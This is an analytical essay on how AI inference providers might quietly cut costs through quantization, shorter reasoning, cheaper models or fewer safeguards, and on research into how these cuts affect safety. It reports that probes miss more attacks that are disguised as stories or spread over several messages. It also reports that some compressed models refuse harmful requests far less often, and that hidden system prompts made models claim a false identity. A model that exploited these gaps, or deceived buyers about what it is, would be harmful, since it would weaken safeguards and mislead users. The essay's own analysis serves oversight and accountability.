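# Incentives for AI providers to quietly trade safety for inference cost

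## What is a buyer of AI answers unable to see?

The strongest large language models need hardware that few of their users own, so most people and companies send their requests over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model and charges for the text it returns. The provider pays for the computing time and electricity each answer uses. It can lower that cost by running a compressed copy of the model, letting the model think less before it answers, passing the request to a smaller model, or leaving out some of the checks that catch harmful requests and answers. Some of these changes are harmless, but others make the answers worse or the service less safe, and a buyer often has no way of knowing that the provider has made them.

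A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Economists have studied sellers of such goods since the 1970s, mostly with mechanics and doctors in mind. How far their results apply to AI depends on what the buyer can observe, which depends partly on who the provider is.

A developer is the company that trained the model. OpenAI and Anthropic serve their own models and keep the weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model) private. A host serves a model that someone else trained and whose weights anyone can download, as Together.ai does with Meta's Llama models. A reseller passes requests on to other providers. One request can go through a reseller and then a host before it reaches a model.

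### The path of a request

A small law firm might use software that summarises contracts with Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's downloadable models, through the reseller OpenRouter. The firm chooses the model, but by default OpenRouter chooses the host. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the company compares hosts on the actual cost of a response, speed, how often they fail or run out of capacity, and whether their calls to outside tools are well formed. It then picks one at random, with the better hosts getting most of the traffic. The firm can read these criteria but can't see the measurements behind any particular choice.

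In a consumer product, software called a router does the same job by sending each request to one model or setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* describes a menu from the GPT-5.4 period that replaced a list of model names with up to three tiers, called Instant, Thinking and Pro. An automatic mode moved a conversation from Instant to Thinking when the question looked complex, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* adds that OpenAI had switched this mode on by default. Users have had some ways to find out which model answered. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that OpenAI put the model's name behind the "Regenerate" button after launching GPT-5 in 2025. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that sensitive conversations might switch models from one message to the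 next, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). All of this information comes from the provider. A user cannot see how hard a question must look to reach the stronger model, or whether that threshold moves when the servers are busy.

The provider may put its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the buyer's text without showing them to the buyer. These instructions can make the model give a false answer when the buyer asks what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, using a hidden system prompt that told them they were Llama from Meta. When asked who they were, the models generally gave the false identity, though they occasionally contradicted it. Even without such an instruction, direct questions about a model's size or compression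 got a reliable answer less than 5% of the time.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and computation. Hosts offer the same open model at several levels of precision. OpenRouter lets buyers filter hosts by level, from 4-bit to 32-bit numbers, and warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. Its list of levels also includes "unknown". If the law firm sets no filter, its contracts may go to any available host. A host could also load a different model. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that bills for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but runs the version with 70 billion. The firm sees the model's name but can't see which file the host loaded.

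Many current models write out a line of thought before they answer, and reasoning effort is how much of this text the provider or the buyer allows. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the GPT-5.5 period, lists settings from "none" to "xhigh". OpenAI does not show the raw reasoning, but it offers a summary on request and reports how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the reasoning took. In the guide's sample record, the model produced 1,186 output tokens, including 1,024 for reasoning, so the buyer paid for all of them but could read only 162. A low count is weak evidence that the provider cut back on reasoning, because the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks by design. Buyers can get the reasoning text itself from some models, as OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* explains.

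Safeguards are components separate from the model, such as classifiers, that check or block requests and answers. A buyer notices a safeguard when it acts. For example, OpenAI promises on its help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* to notify users if its guardrails lead to a temporary restriction. When a request passes, the buyer gets an answer but no sign of how many checks the request went through, if any.

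A provider may return log probabilities with the answer. These record the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, and sometimes to the top alternatives. They help a buyer check which model is running. When Cai and colleagues compared 11 providers in March 2025, seven returned log probabilities in some form, while Amazon's Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned none.

Finally, buyers cannot verify how much computation they are paying for. Businesses that connect their own software usually pay per token. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the provider observes the whole generation process, while the user observes only the tokens the provider chooses to report. This creates what economists call moral hazard, where one party can act unseen at the other's expense. Consumers more often pay a flat subscription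 with usage limits and receive no account of the computation behind each answer.

The serving configuration is everything in this chain, except the buyer's prompt, that shapes an answer. A degraded variant is a configuration that is cheaper and in some way worse than the one the buyer believes is running.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970, Phillip Nelson divided goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only after opening it. (Both examples come from *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.) *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which a buyer can't fully judge even after using them, with repair services as the typical case. A driver who collects a working car knows the fault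 is gone, but not whether the garage replaced the part on the bill or whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

An AI service has attributes of each kind. Buyers can see the price per token before they buy, and they learn about speed and style by using the service. Precision, the reasoning actually done and the safeguards actually running are credence attributes, which few buyers can check even after use.

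In the standard account, which *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out, the customer does not know what quality he needs, and the expert who makes the diagnosis also sells the cure. ChatGPT's automatic mode fits this well, since the provider's software judges how hard the question is and then supplies a cheap or an expensive answer. The law firm, by contrast, has decided what it wants but cannot verify that it got it, like a shopper buying free-range eggs. Economists call such products "label credence goods", a term *Contesting fake news* (2025) applies to goods whose attributes "remain undetected even after consumption". Most hidden changes to a serving configuration resemble this second case, which matters for remedies because an outsider can in principle certify a label without knowing what the customer needed.

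### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways of exploiting a customer. Undertreatment is giving a simple, cheap treatment to someone who needs a sophisticated one. Overtreatment is giving an expensive treatment whose extra benefit is smaller than its extra cost. Overcharging is billing for an expensive treatment when the customer needed and received a cheap one.

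All of them have counterparts in AI. A provider undertreats when it sends a hard question to a small model, or when it serves 4-bit weights to a customer who is paying for 16-bit weights and gets worse results because of it. It overtreats when it lets a model reason at length, at the buyer's expense, over a question that didn't need it. Artola Velasco and colleagues give an example of overcharging. A user asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider doubles the bill for the same text by reporting four tokens instead, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus".

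If a buyer pays for the full model but gets a compressed copy, and the question is so easy that both would have answered it alike, then strictly speaking the buyer has been overcharged, since the cheaper treatment was enough. It is simpler to call this undertreatment too, because the provider makes a single decision about which weights to load and will rarely know which customers needed the better ones.

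Providers are tempted to swap in a cheaper model under both per-token pricing and flat subscriptions, but to cut reasoning short mainly under subscriptions. If a provider charges a price *r* per token and each token costs *c* to generate, its profit on an answer of *n* tokens is (*r* − *c*) × *n*. It can raise that profit by lowering *c* with a cheaper model or by raising *n*, honestly or otherwise. Cutting reasoning short lowers *n*, which loses money as long as each token earns a margin. Under a flat subscription, the month's revenue from a customer is fixed, so the provider saves money by using a cheaper model or generating fewer tokens, and padding answers loses it money.

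How a seller can cheat also depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customer pays only if the car runs. The garage cannot undertreat, so it does a minor repair and bills for a major one. If the customer also asks to see the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for a part it did not fit, but it may fit one the car did not need. There is some evidence that knowledge protects customers. The same article cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. A buyer of AI answers has no replaced parts to inspect. He can sometimes tell whether an answer works, but how well he can tell differs between safety and general quality.

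### Why safety is harder to judge than quality

A lawyer who checks a summary against the contract will notice a missing clause, and a programmer can run the code. Buyers make such checks every day, though unevenly. Safety concerns other behaviour, such as whether the model declines to help with a fraud, whether it resists instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, and how it answers someone in a crisis.

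Failures of this sort are rare in ordinary use, so they are hard to count. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound configuration fails dangerously once in 10,000 requests and a degraded one twice. A buyer who sends 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures from the sound configuration and about an 82% chance of seeing none from the degraded one. Most customers of either service would therefore see no failures, even though the risk is twice as high with the degraded one.

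The harm from weaker safeguards also tends to fall on people other than the buyer. The law firm does not ask for phishing emails, and the people who receive them are usually not customers of the provider whose model wrote them. The customer who does ask for them is better off without the safeguard. Even a buyer with no bad intent may prefer a service with fewer safeguards, since safeguards add delay and sometimes block harmless requests.

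A buyer also cannot tell from an ordinary answer that a safeguard is missing. Quantization slightly shifts the probabilities of everything a model writes, so an outsider with enough samples can test for it. But if a provider switches off a classifier that would have let the law firm's requests through anyway, the summaries do not change. An outsider could notice only by sending requests that the classifier should have stopped, and few customers have a reason to do that.

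Quality and safety can therefore decline separately. Removing a safeguard may leave the answers as good as before, or make them quicker. Compression may make a model less accurate without weakening its refusals, or the reverse. Cai and colleagues warn that compression might inadvertently affect safety, but whether it does has to be tested. Concealment is separate from both because it concerns what the provider told its customers, and a provider can conceal a change that turns out to be harmless.

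### Cheaper products, disclosed changes, accidents and concealed cuts

Much cheap service is sold honestly. OpenAI publishes separate prices for batch work and for a fast mode, and in the GPT-5.5 period its quick model could take in 16,000 tokens of text on the free plan, 32,000 on the Plus plan and 128,000 on the Pro plan. Anyone could look this up before paying. Providers also openly reduce services that customers are already using. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes that subscribers to its Go plan would get a mini version of its voice model instead of the full one, for up to three hours a day. A Go subscriber who dislikes the change can cancel.

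Accidents are different because the provider does not intend them and may learn of them after its customers do. A faulty update can make answers worse for weeks without lowering the provider's costs. If the provider finds the fault but says nothing and keeps charging full price, it is then concealing the fault.

A cut is concealed when the provider knows it is serving something cheaper and in some respect worse than its customers believe, and does not tell them. The provider may mean well. For example, Cai and colleagues mention providers that reroute requests to another variant of a model when the right one is overloaded. If undisclosed, this still breaks the implicit contract with the user. Whether anyone can detect a cut matters much more when it is concealed, because customers who know about a cut can pay more, go elsewhere or complain.

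A buyer may be unable to tell these cases apart, though. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with automatic routing, some users found that the router did not always pick the most capable version for the task, and The Decoder reported that some suspected the company of steering costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI later raised the limit on its reasoning mode to 3,000 messages a week, and ChatGPT switched users who reached it to a smaller model. A disappointing answer that autumn might have resulted from a routing mistake, the published limit, a bug or a deliberate attempt to save money. OpenAI could have identified the cause from its routing rules and server logs, which users could not see.

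## How much can a provider save by serving a cheaper variant?

A provider pays for its chips by the hour, whether or not they are busy, so a token costs roughly the hourly price of the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce per hour. If a cheaper variant lets the same chips produce *s* times as many tokens, the cost per token falls by a fraction 1 − 1/*s*. Doubling the output saves half, and tripling it saves two thirds. The provider only realizes this saving if it has enough customers to fill the freed capacity or can make do with fewer chips.

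A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. In *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) explain that computing speed limits the first phase and memory speed limits the second. Storing the same model in fewer bits can therefore make it much cheaper to run.

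### Fewer bits for the weights

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters, such as the law firm's Llama 3.3 70B, needs 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits, before overheads. On chips with 80 GB of memory, the 16-bit version needs two chips and the 4-bit version needs one. The 4-bit version also leaves more memory free, 45 GB compared with 20 GB across the two chips, which the host can use to serve more customers at once.

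Serving more requests at once saves money because the chip can fetch the weights once for the whole batch, and a 4-bit model leaves more memory for larger batches. In *ReQAT* (2026), a study of 4-bit reasoning models, the 4-bit version produced up to 3.13 times as many tokens as the 16-bit version on Nvidia's B200 chip, which cuts the cost per token by up to 68%. When both had enough memory for the same batch, the 4-bit version still produced 1.8 or 1.9 times as many, probably because 4-bit arithmetic is faster. For a small model on a consumer graphics card, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the gain at 1.6 times, with 41% less energy.

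Part of this spread comes from the hardware. On a chip without circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, the software converts the numbers back to 16 bits before using them, so the host saves memory but, as Singh and colleagues point out, doesn't get faster arithmetic. These comparisons all start from 16 bits, and a host that already serves a model openly at 8 bits has less to gain from quietly switching to 4.

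Some developers openly accept slightly lower quality to make a model cheaper to run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, compares three versions with 4-bit weights that differ in the precision of their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations but did not fall with 8-bit or 16-bit ones. The developers still released the version with 4-bit activations, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips run at full 4-bit speed only when weights and activations both have 4 bits. A host that served this version under the name of the 16-bit model would save just as much, and its customers probably wouldn't notice a drop of that size.

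### Fewer bits for the attention cache

To write the next token, a model uses every earlier token in the conversation, in a step called attention. To avoid processing all the earlier text again each time, the model stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, in an attention cache, or KV cache. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the model builds the cache while it processes the prompt, then reads and extends it with every token it writes.

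The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations. Singh and colleagues give its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × requests × bytes per number.

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so its key-value cache takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits. A 10,000-token contract therefore needs 3.3 GB. If we ignore other working memory, the 20 GB left on the two chips can hold six such contracts, while the 45 GB left on the single chip can hold thirteen. If the cache is also stored at 4 bits, the single chip can hold about fifty.

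A smaller cache is also quicker to read. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that attention ran 1.77 to 2.17 times as fast over a 4-bit cache as over an 8-bit one, for batches of 32 requests or more. A whole answer speeds up by less, because attention is only one step in generating it. The benefit is greatest for long conversations, where the chip spends more of its time reading the cache.

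### Less reasoning, and less memory of it

Lowering reasoning effort reduces the number of tokens the model writes. In the sample record from OpenAI's developer guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so halving the reasoning would cut the output by 43%, and removing it would cut it by 86%. A single record may not be representative of average traffic. On a flat subscription, the provider would keep all of any saving.

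Some of the reasoning that models write out is unnecessary. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, cite research finding that models often "overthink" simple questions and "underthink" hard ones, and other work in which written-out reasoning helped mainly with maths and logic. A provider that reduces effort only on easy questions may do no harm. But a provider that lowers the effort setting for everyone saves more, and the customer sees the same thing in both cases.

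A provider can also save money by deleting old reasoning. An AI agent working on a long task sends its history back to the model at every step, and that history can include the reasoning from earlier steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 of visible text. When the twentieth step begins, the history holds 22,800 tokens, of which 19,000 are old reasoning. Those 19,000 tokens would take up about 6 GB in Llama 3.3 70B's 16-bit cache. Deleting them frees that memory and reduces the data that must be read to generate each new token, but the model then no longer has the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

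Pruning can also raise costs. Providers store the computation for text they have already processed and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. If a provider deletes something from the middle, it has to process everything after that point again. OpenAI avoids this in its coding agent by adding new material only at the end of the history and leaving the earlier text unchanged. Pruning therefore saves the most when the stored computation has already expired, or when so much of the task remains that the savings from a shorter history outweigh the cost of reprocessing.

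### Smaller models

Moslem and Kelleher describe both routers, which choose a model before it answers, and cascades, which try the small model first and call the large one only if the first answer looks inadequate.

Prices give a rough idea of the possible savings. OpenAI charges 80% less for Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family, than for the flagship, Sol. Prices can differ from running costs, but if Luna also costs a fifth as much to run, a router that sends it half of the requests saves 40%, minus the small cost of the router. A cascade that tries Luna on every request and passes half of them on to Sol saves 30%, because those requests run on both models.

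The operator controls this saving with a single number. In BEST-Route, one system that Moslem and Kelleher describe, a higher threshold sends more requests to the large model, which gives better answers at a higher cost. Lowering the threshold a little moves some borderline requests to the small model, with no new software and no change that a customer could identify.

A provider has the strongest incentive to serve a cheaper variant when its servers are nearly full. In the simple queueing model that Singh and colleagues use, the average response takes 1/(1 − *u*) times as long as the computation itself, where *u* is the share of time the server is busy. At 95% busy, the average response takes 20 times as long as the computation. If the provider shortens the computation by 10%, the server is busy 85.5% of the time and the average response time falls by more than two thirds. A small cut in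 computation at peak hours can therefore spare the provider from turning customers away or buying more chips.

A provider can also replace the large model for every request. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The provider pays for the training once, and every answer then takes less memory and computation. The swap that Cai and colleagues imagined, from Llama with 405 billion parameters to Llama with 70 billion, illustrates the scale of the savings, whether or not the smaller model is distilled. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights shrink from 810 GB to 140 GB, so they fit on two 80 GB chips instead of eleven, and the arithmetic per token falls by 83%. Parameter counts are a poorer guide for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Beam, an open model from the AI company Reflection, uses about 23 billion of its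 501 billion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It therefore needs memory for all 501 billion parameters, even though its computation per token is closer to that of a 23-billion-parameter model.

A smaller or cheaper model is not always worse. OpenAI says that Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, matches the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. If a provider quietly replaced GPT-5.5 with Terra, its customers might lose little or nothing.

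### Savings that lose nothing

Providers can also lower costs without changing what the customer gets. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level programs that run the model on its chips. Together with other improvements to those programs, this cut serving costs by 20%. Better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly so that fewer chips sit idle, brought a further reduction that OpenAI calls dramatic but does not quantify.

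Another method is speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the more expensive main model checks them all in a single pass. When it accepts them, that pass yields several tokens instead of one. Done correctly, this doesn't change the quality of the answer, because the customer receives only tokens the main model has accepted. Improvements to the draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient.

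OpenAI reported the 20% and 15% figures itself and published no before-and-after test of answer quality with them. Still, they show why a customer can't infer a hidden cut from a faster answer or a lower price. Cheaper inference also slightly weakens the incentive to degrade answers, because a provider has less money to save on each one.

### What safeguards cost

Safeguards used to add substantially to a provider's computing bill. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system of two extra language models, one checking what users sent and the other checking what Claude wrote. In tests on chemical-weapons questions, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) from 86% to under 5%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computation. The last figure is estimated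 from the cost per token on a sample of real requests and assumes efficient software. A provider that switched off such a system would have saved about 19% of its total computing bill.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs and paid people to attack each one. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

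| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output (older design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

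The design that needs the least compute uses a probe, a very small classifier that runs on activations the main model has already computed. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate checking model with 4 billion parameters. The probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier.

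The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older system's overhead, which was 23.7% of the cost of running the model. The new design therefore adds about 0.8% to that cost, close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The evidence on cost is firmer than the evidence that the new design is also the safest. Attackers found only one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three to four expected at the older design's rate, but the difference could partly be luck.

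Probes make more mistakes than good language-model checkers in some settings. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared both on the same responses. The text checker Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as one of the probes. Given one harmful and one safe response, Qwen3Guard ranked the harmful one as more dangerous 99.6% of the time, compared with 97.1% for that probe and 98.2% for the best probe. When flagging responses as they were being written, Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful responses and the lower-compute probe caught 91.3%. However, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses, compared with 1.7% for the probe.

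A cheaper safety check can miss more attacks when the request is disguised or spread over several messages. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as checking with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both missed 8.6% of short, plain attack requests. The probe missed more than Flash when the attack unfolded over several messages (26% against 14%) and when another model had rewritten the request as an innocent-looking story (42% against 21%). It missed fewer known jailbreaks (2.4% against 8.7%).

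Cascades are meant to match the accuracy of the expensive checker at close to the cost of the cheap one. When Kramár and colleagues called Flash only where the probe's score was unclear, the combination had lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which does further calculations only on unclear inputs. This probe performed as well as one that ran every calculation each time, and it cost little more than the simplest probe.

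Sending an input to an expensive checker when a cheap probe's score is unclear doesn't always help, because the checker may get the same case wrong. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, trained a second probe to predict whether the expensive checker would improve the verdict. With at most 35% of inputs going to the checker, using this prediction to choose them was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most uncertain ones. A provider may therefore be able to call its expensive checker less often without losing safety, if it picks the right cases.

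Some safeguards are expensive, however. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation in some of the company's launches, which adds up to 19% to the computation used for everything else. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small classifiers first, then has a reasoning model compare the answer with a detailed policy. For images and video, the reasoning model checks the output step by step. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives this model F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 82.8% and 81.3% on two moderation tests. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, so paying more for a checker does not guarantee more accuracy.

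For text, providers now have much less reason to remove safeguards to save on computing than they did in early 2025. Switching off Anthropic's newer system would save about 1% of the computing bill, and quietly passing 2% of exchanges to the larger classifier instead of 5.5% would save well under 1%. Sending half of the requests to a model that costs a fifth as much would still save about 40%. A provider that only wants to cut computing costs would do better to start with effort, routing and precision, though these savings estimates don't show whether such cuts also weaken safety.

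The 1% figure depends on access to the model's activations. A host has that access but must train its own probe. A reseller doesn't, so it would have to pay for a separate checker that reads the text.

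## Does cheaper serving make a model less safe?

Researchers have studied how lower precision, shorter reasoning and smaller models affect safety, mostly by measuring the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. It covers only part of safety, since a model that never helps with malware may still give bad advice to someone in a crisis. But it is easy to measure, and testers can compare an original model with a cheaper variant by sending both the same requests.

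### Compressed weights

People who compress a model often take a good quality score as a sign that its safety has survived too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six open models. Most of the compressed copies were GGUF files, which people mainly use to run models on their own computers, at about 2 to 8 bits per weight. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

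Kadadekar scored quality with BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference text, and with measures of wording and coherence. The safety tests included plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions about truthfulness and social bias, and another AI model judged the responses. A compressed copy counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by at most two percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten.

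Nine copies met this definition. A tenth, the last in the table, narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
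| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies were hidden dangers. Two of the other four, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. None of the 22 GGUF copies with 4 bits or more was a hidden danger, and their refusal rates, as the AI judge scored them, changed by at most 2.7 points. Kadadekar's wider safety checks still rejected one of the six 4-bit GGUF files. AWQ, GPTQ and the 4-bit GGUF format all store weights at a similar precision but had different results, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether a copy is safe.

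The largest drops in the table call for some caution. A compressed model is unlikely to write much better than the original, so the 8-point gains for Llama 3.2 1B probably reflect a weakness in BERTScore. The results for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B at 4 bits are more convincing, because the models' quality scores barely moved while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 23 points.

Quality was no better as a general guide to safety. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways, and in every pair the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. BERTScore and the refusal rate, for example, moved together in three models and in opposite directions in the other three. Each model had only a few compressed copies, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the nine hidden dangers.

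A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them. The relabelling did not change the classification of any copy in the table. However, no person checked the labels, the largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and every test was a single message in English.

Kadadekar also looked for a quicker way to spot the dangerous copies. Inspecting the models' internals helped little, because a direction in their activations that researchers have closely linked to refusing stayed almost the same in every compressed copy examined, including those that refused far less. The wording of refusals was more useful, since copies that had lost refusals tended to begin the remaining ones in more varied ways. A screen based on such features flagged all ten copies in the table and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed copies. But Kadadekar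 tuned it on those same copies, so it may do worse on others.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different internal test and applies it to six small models at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. The test checks whether a model's activations, before it writes anything, distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that only sound alarming. Such a test might reveal a weakness that a fixed set of harmful requests would miss.

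### Why some compressed models refuse more

Compression adds a small rounding error to every weight. This might weaken refusals because any disturbance of that size would, or because of the particular pattern of the errors. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested both explanations on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the other, Kaya gave the model a jailbreak prompt and let it start the answer itself.

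Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. An AI judge found that when Kaya supplied the opening, the original Qwen2.5 3B wrote harmful content in 18.0% of cases and its 4-bit copy in 24.2%. Kaya also labelled a sample of the answers by hand and found a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

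The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A customer with an unusual but legitimate request would get worse service from this copy, even though it scores better on a test of harmful requests.

To find out whether the pattern of the errors mattered, Kaya made six more copies of each affected model, with random errors as large as the real ones. On average, these copies complied almost as often as the originals, with rates 0.4 points higher for Qwen and 1.1 points lower for Llama. Kaya then added the real errors with their signs reversed, and the estimated effects also reversed, although neither was statistically significant by itself. When Kaya halved the real errors in Llama, the model predicted text almost as well as the original, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts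 was still 5.8 points lower. The changes came from the specific rounding errors, which differ from one compressed copy to the next.

This helps explain why such tests disagree. In Kadadekar's tests, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B refused over 20 points less often than the original. In Kaya's tests of the same model and methods, the AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. The prompts differed, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a buyer cannot tell whether a model refuses more or less than the original just from knowing that the host uses a 4-bit AWQ copy. The two researchers agree on the 4-bit GGUF format. Kaya tested it on the two affected models, and neither changed significantly.

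Kaya's 8-bit copies also changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of requests when Kaya supplied the opening. But about as many answers changed from harmful to safe as from safe to harmful, so the overall rates hardly changed. Many of these answers were borderline between complying and refusing, where a slightly different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

### Compressed attention caches

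A host can also compress only the attention cache and leave the weights unchanged. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested this on 11 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They sent each model 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, first with a 16-bit cache and then with smaller ones.

The main measure is the share of the requests a model refused with the 16-bit cache that it answered after compression. With an 8-bit cache, this share ranged from 0.5% to 10% across the models. With a 4-bit cache, it was between 0.4% and 20% for ten models and 85.5% for the other, Qwen2.5 7B. With a 2-bit cache, it was between 50% and 96%.

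These figures overstate the danger of moderate compression because they leave out requests that the model answered before compression and refused after it. Mistral 7B refused 114 of the 320 requests with a 16-bit cache. With a 4-bit cache, it answered 23 of those (the 20% at the top of the range) but refused 16 that it had answered before, so its refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%. Among the ten models other than Qwen2.5 7B, the refusal rate rose in five and fell in five, by at most five points. Most of the changes at 8 and 4 bits may be the same kind of reshuffling that Kaya observed.

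At 2 bits, models do lose refusals, but they lose their other abilities too. Xu and colleagues tracked quality with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. It rose roughly tenfold or more in every model at 2 bits, and from 6.4 to 1,634 in Llama 3.1 8B. The models also lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Yi-1.5 9B refused 2% of safe requests with a 16-bit cache and 85% with a 2-bit one. Customers would notice these problems within minutes, as they would with Qwen2.5 7B at 4 bits, where perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000.

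A host could more easily overlook moderate damage. With a 3-bit cache, the perplexity of Yi-1.5 9B rose from 5.3 to 6.7, which a careful test would detect but which is far from a collapse. Its refusal rate fell from 44% to 33% on HarmBench and from 92% to 75% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

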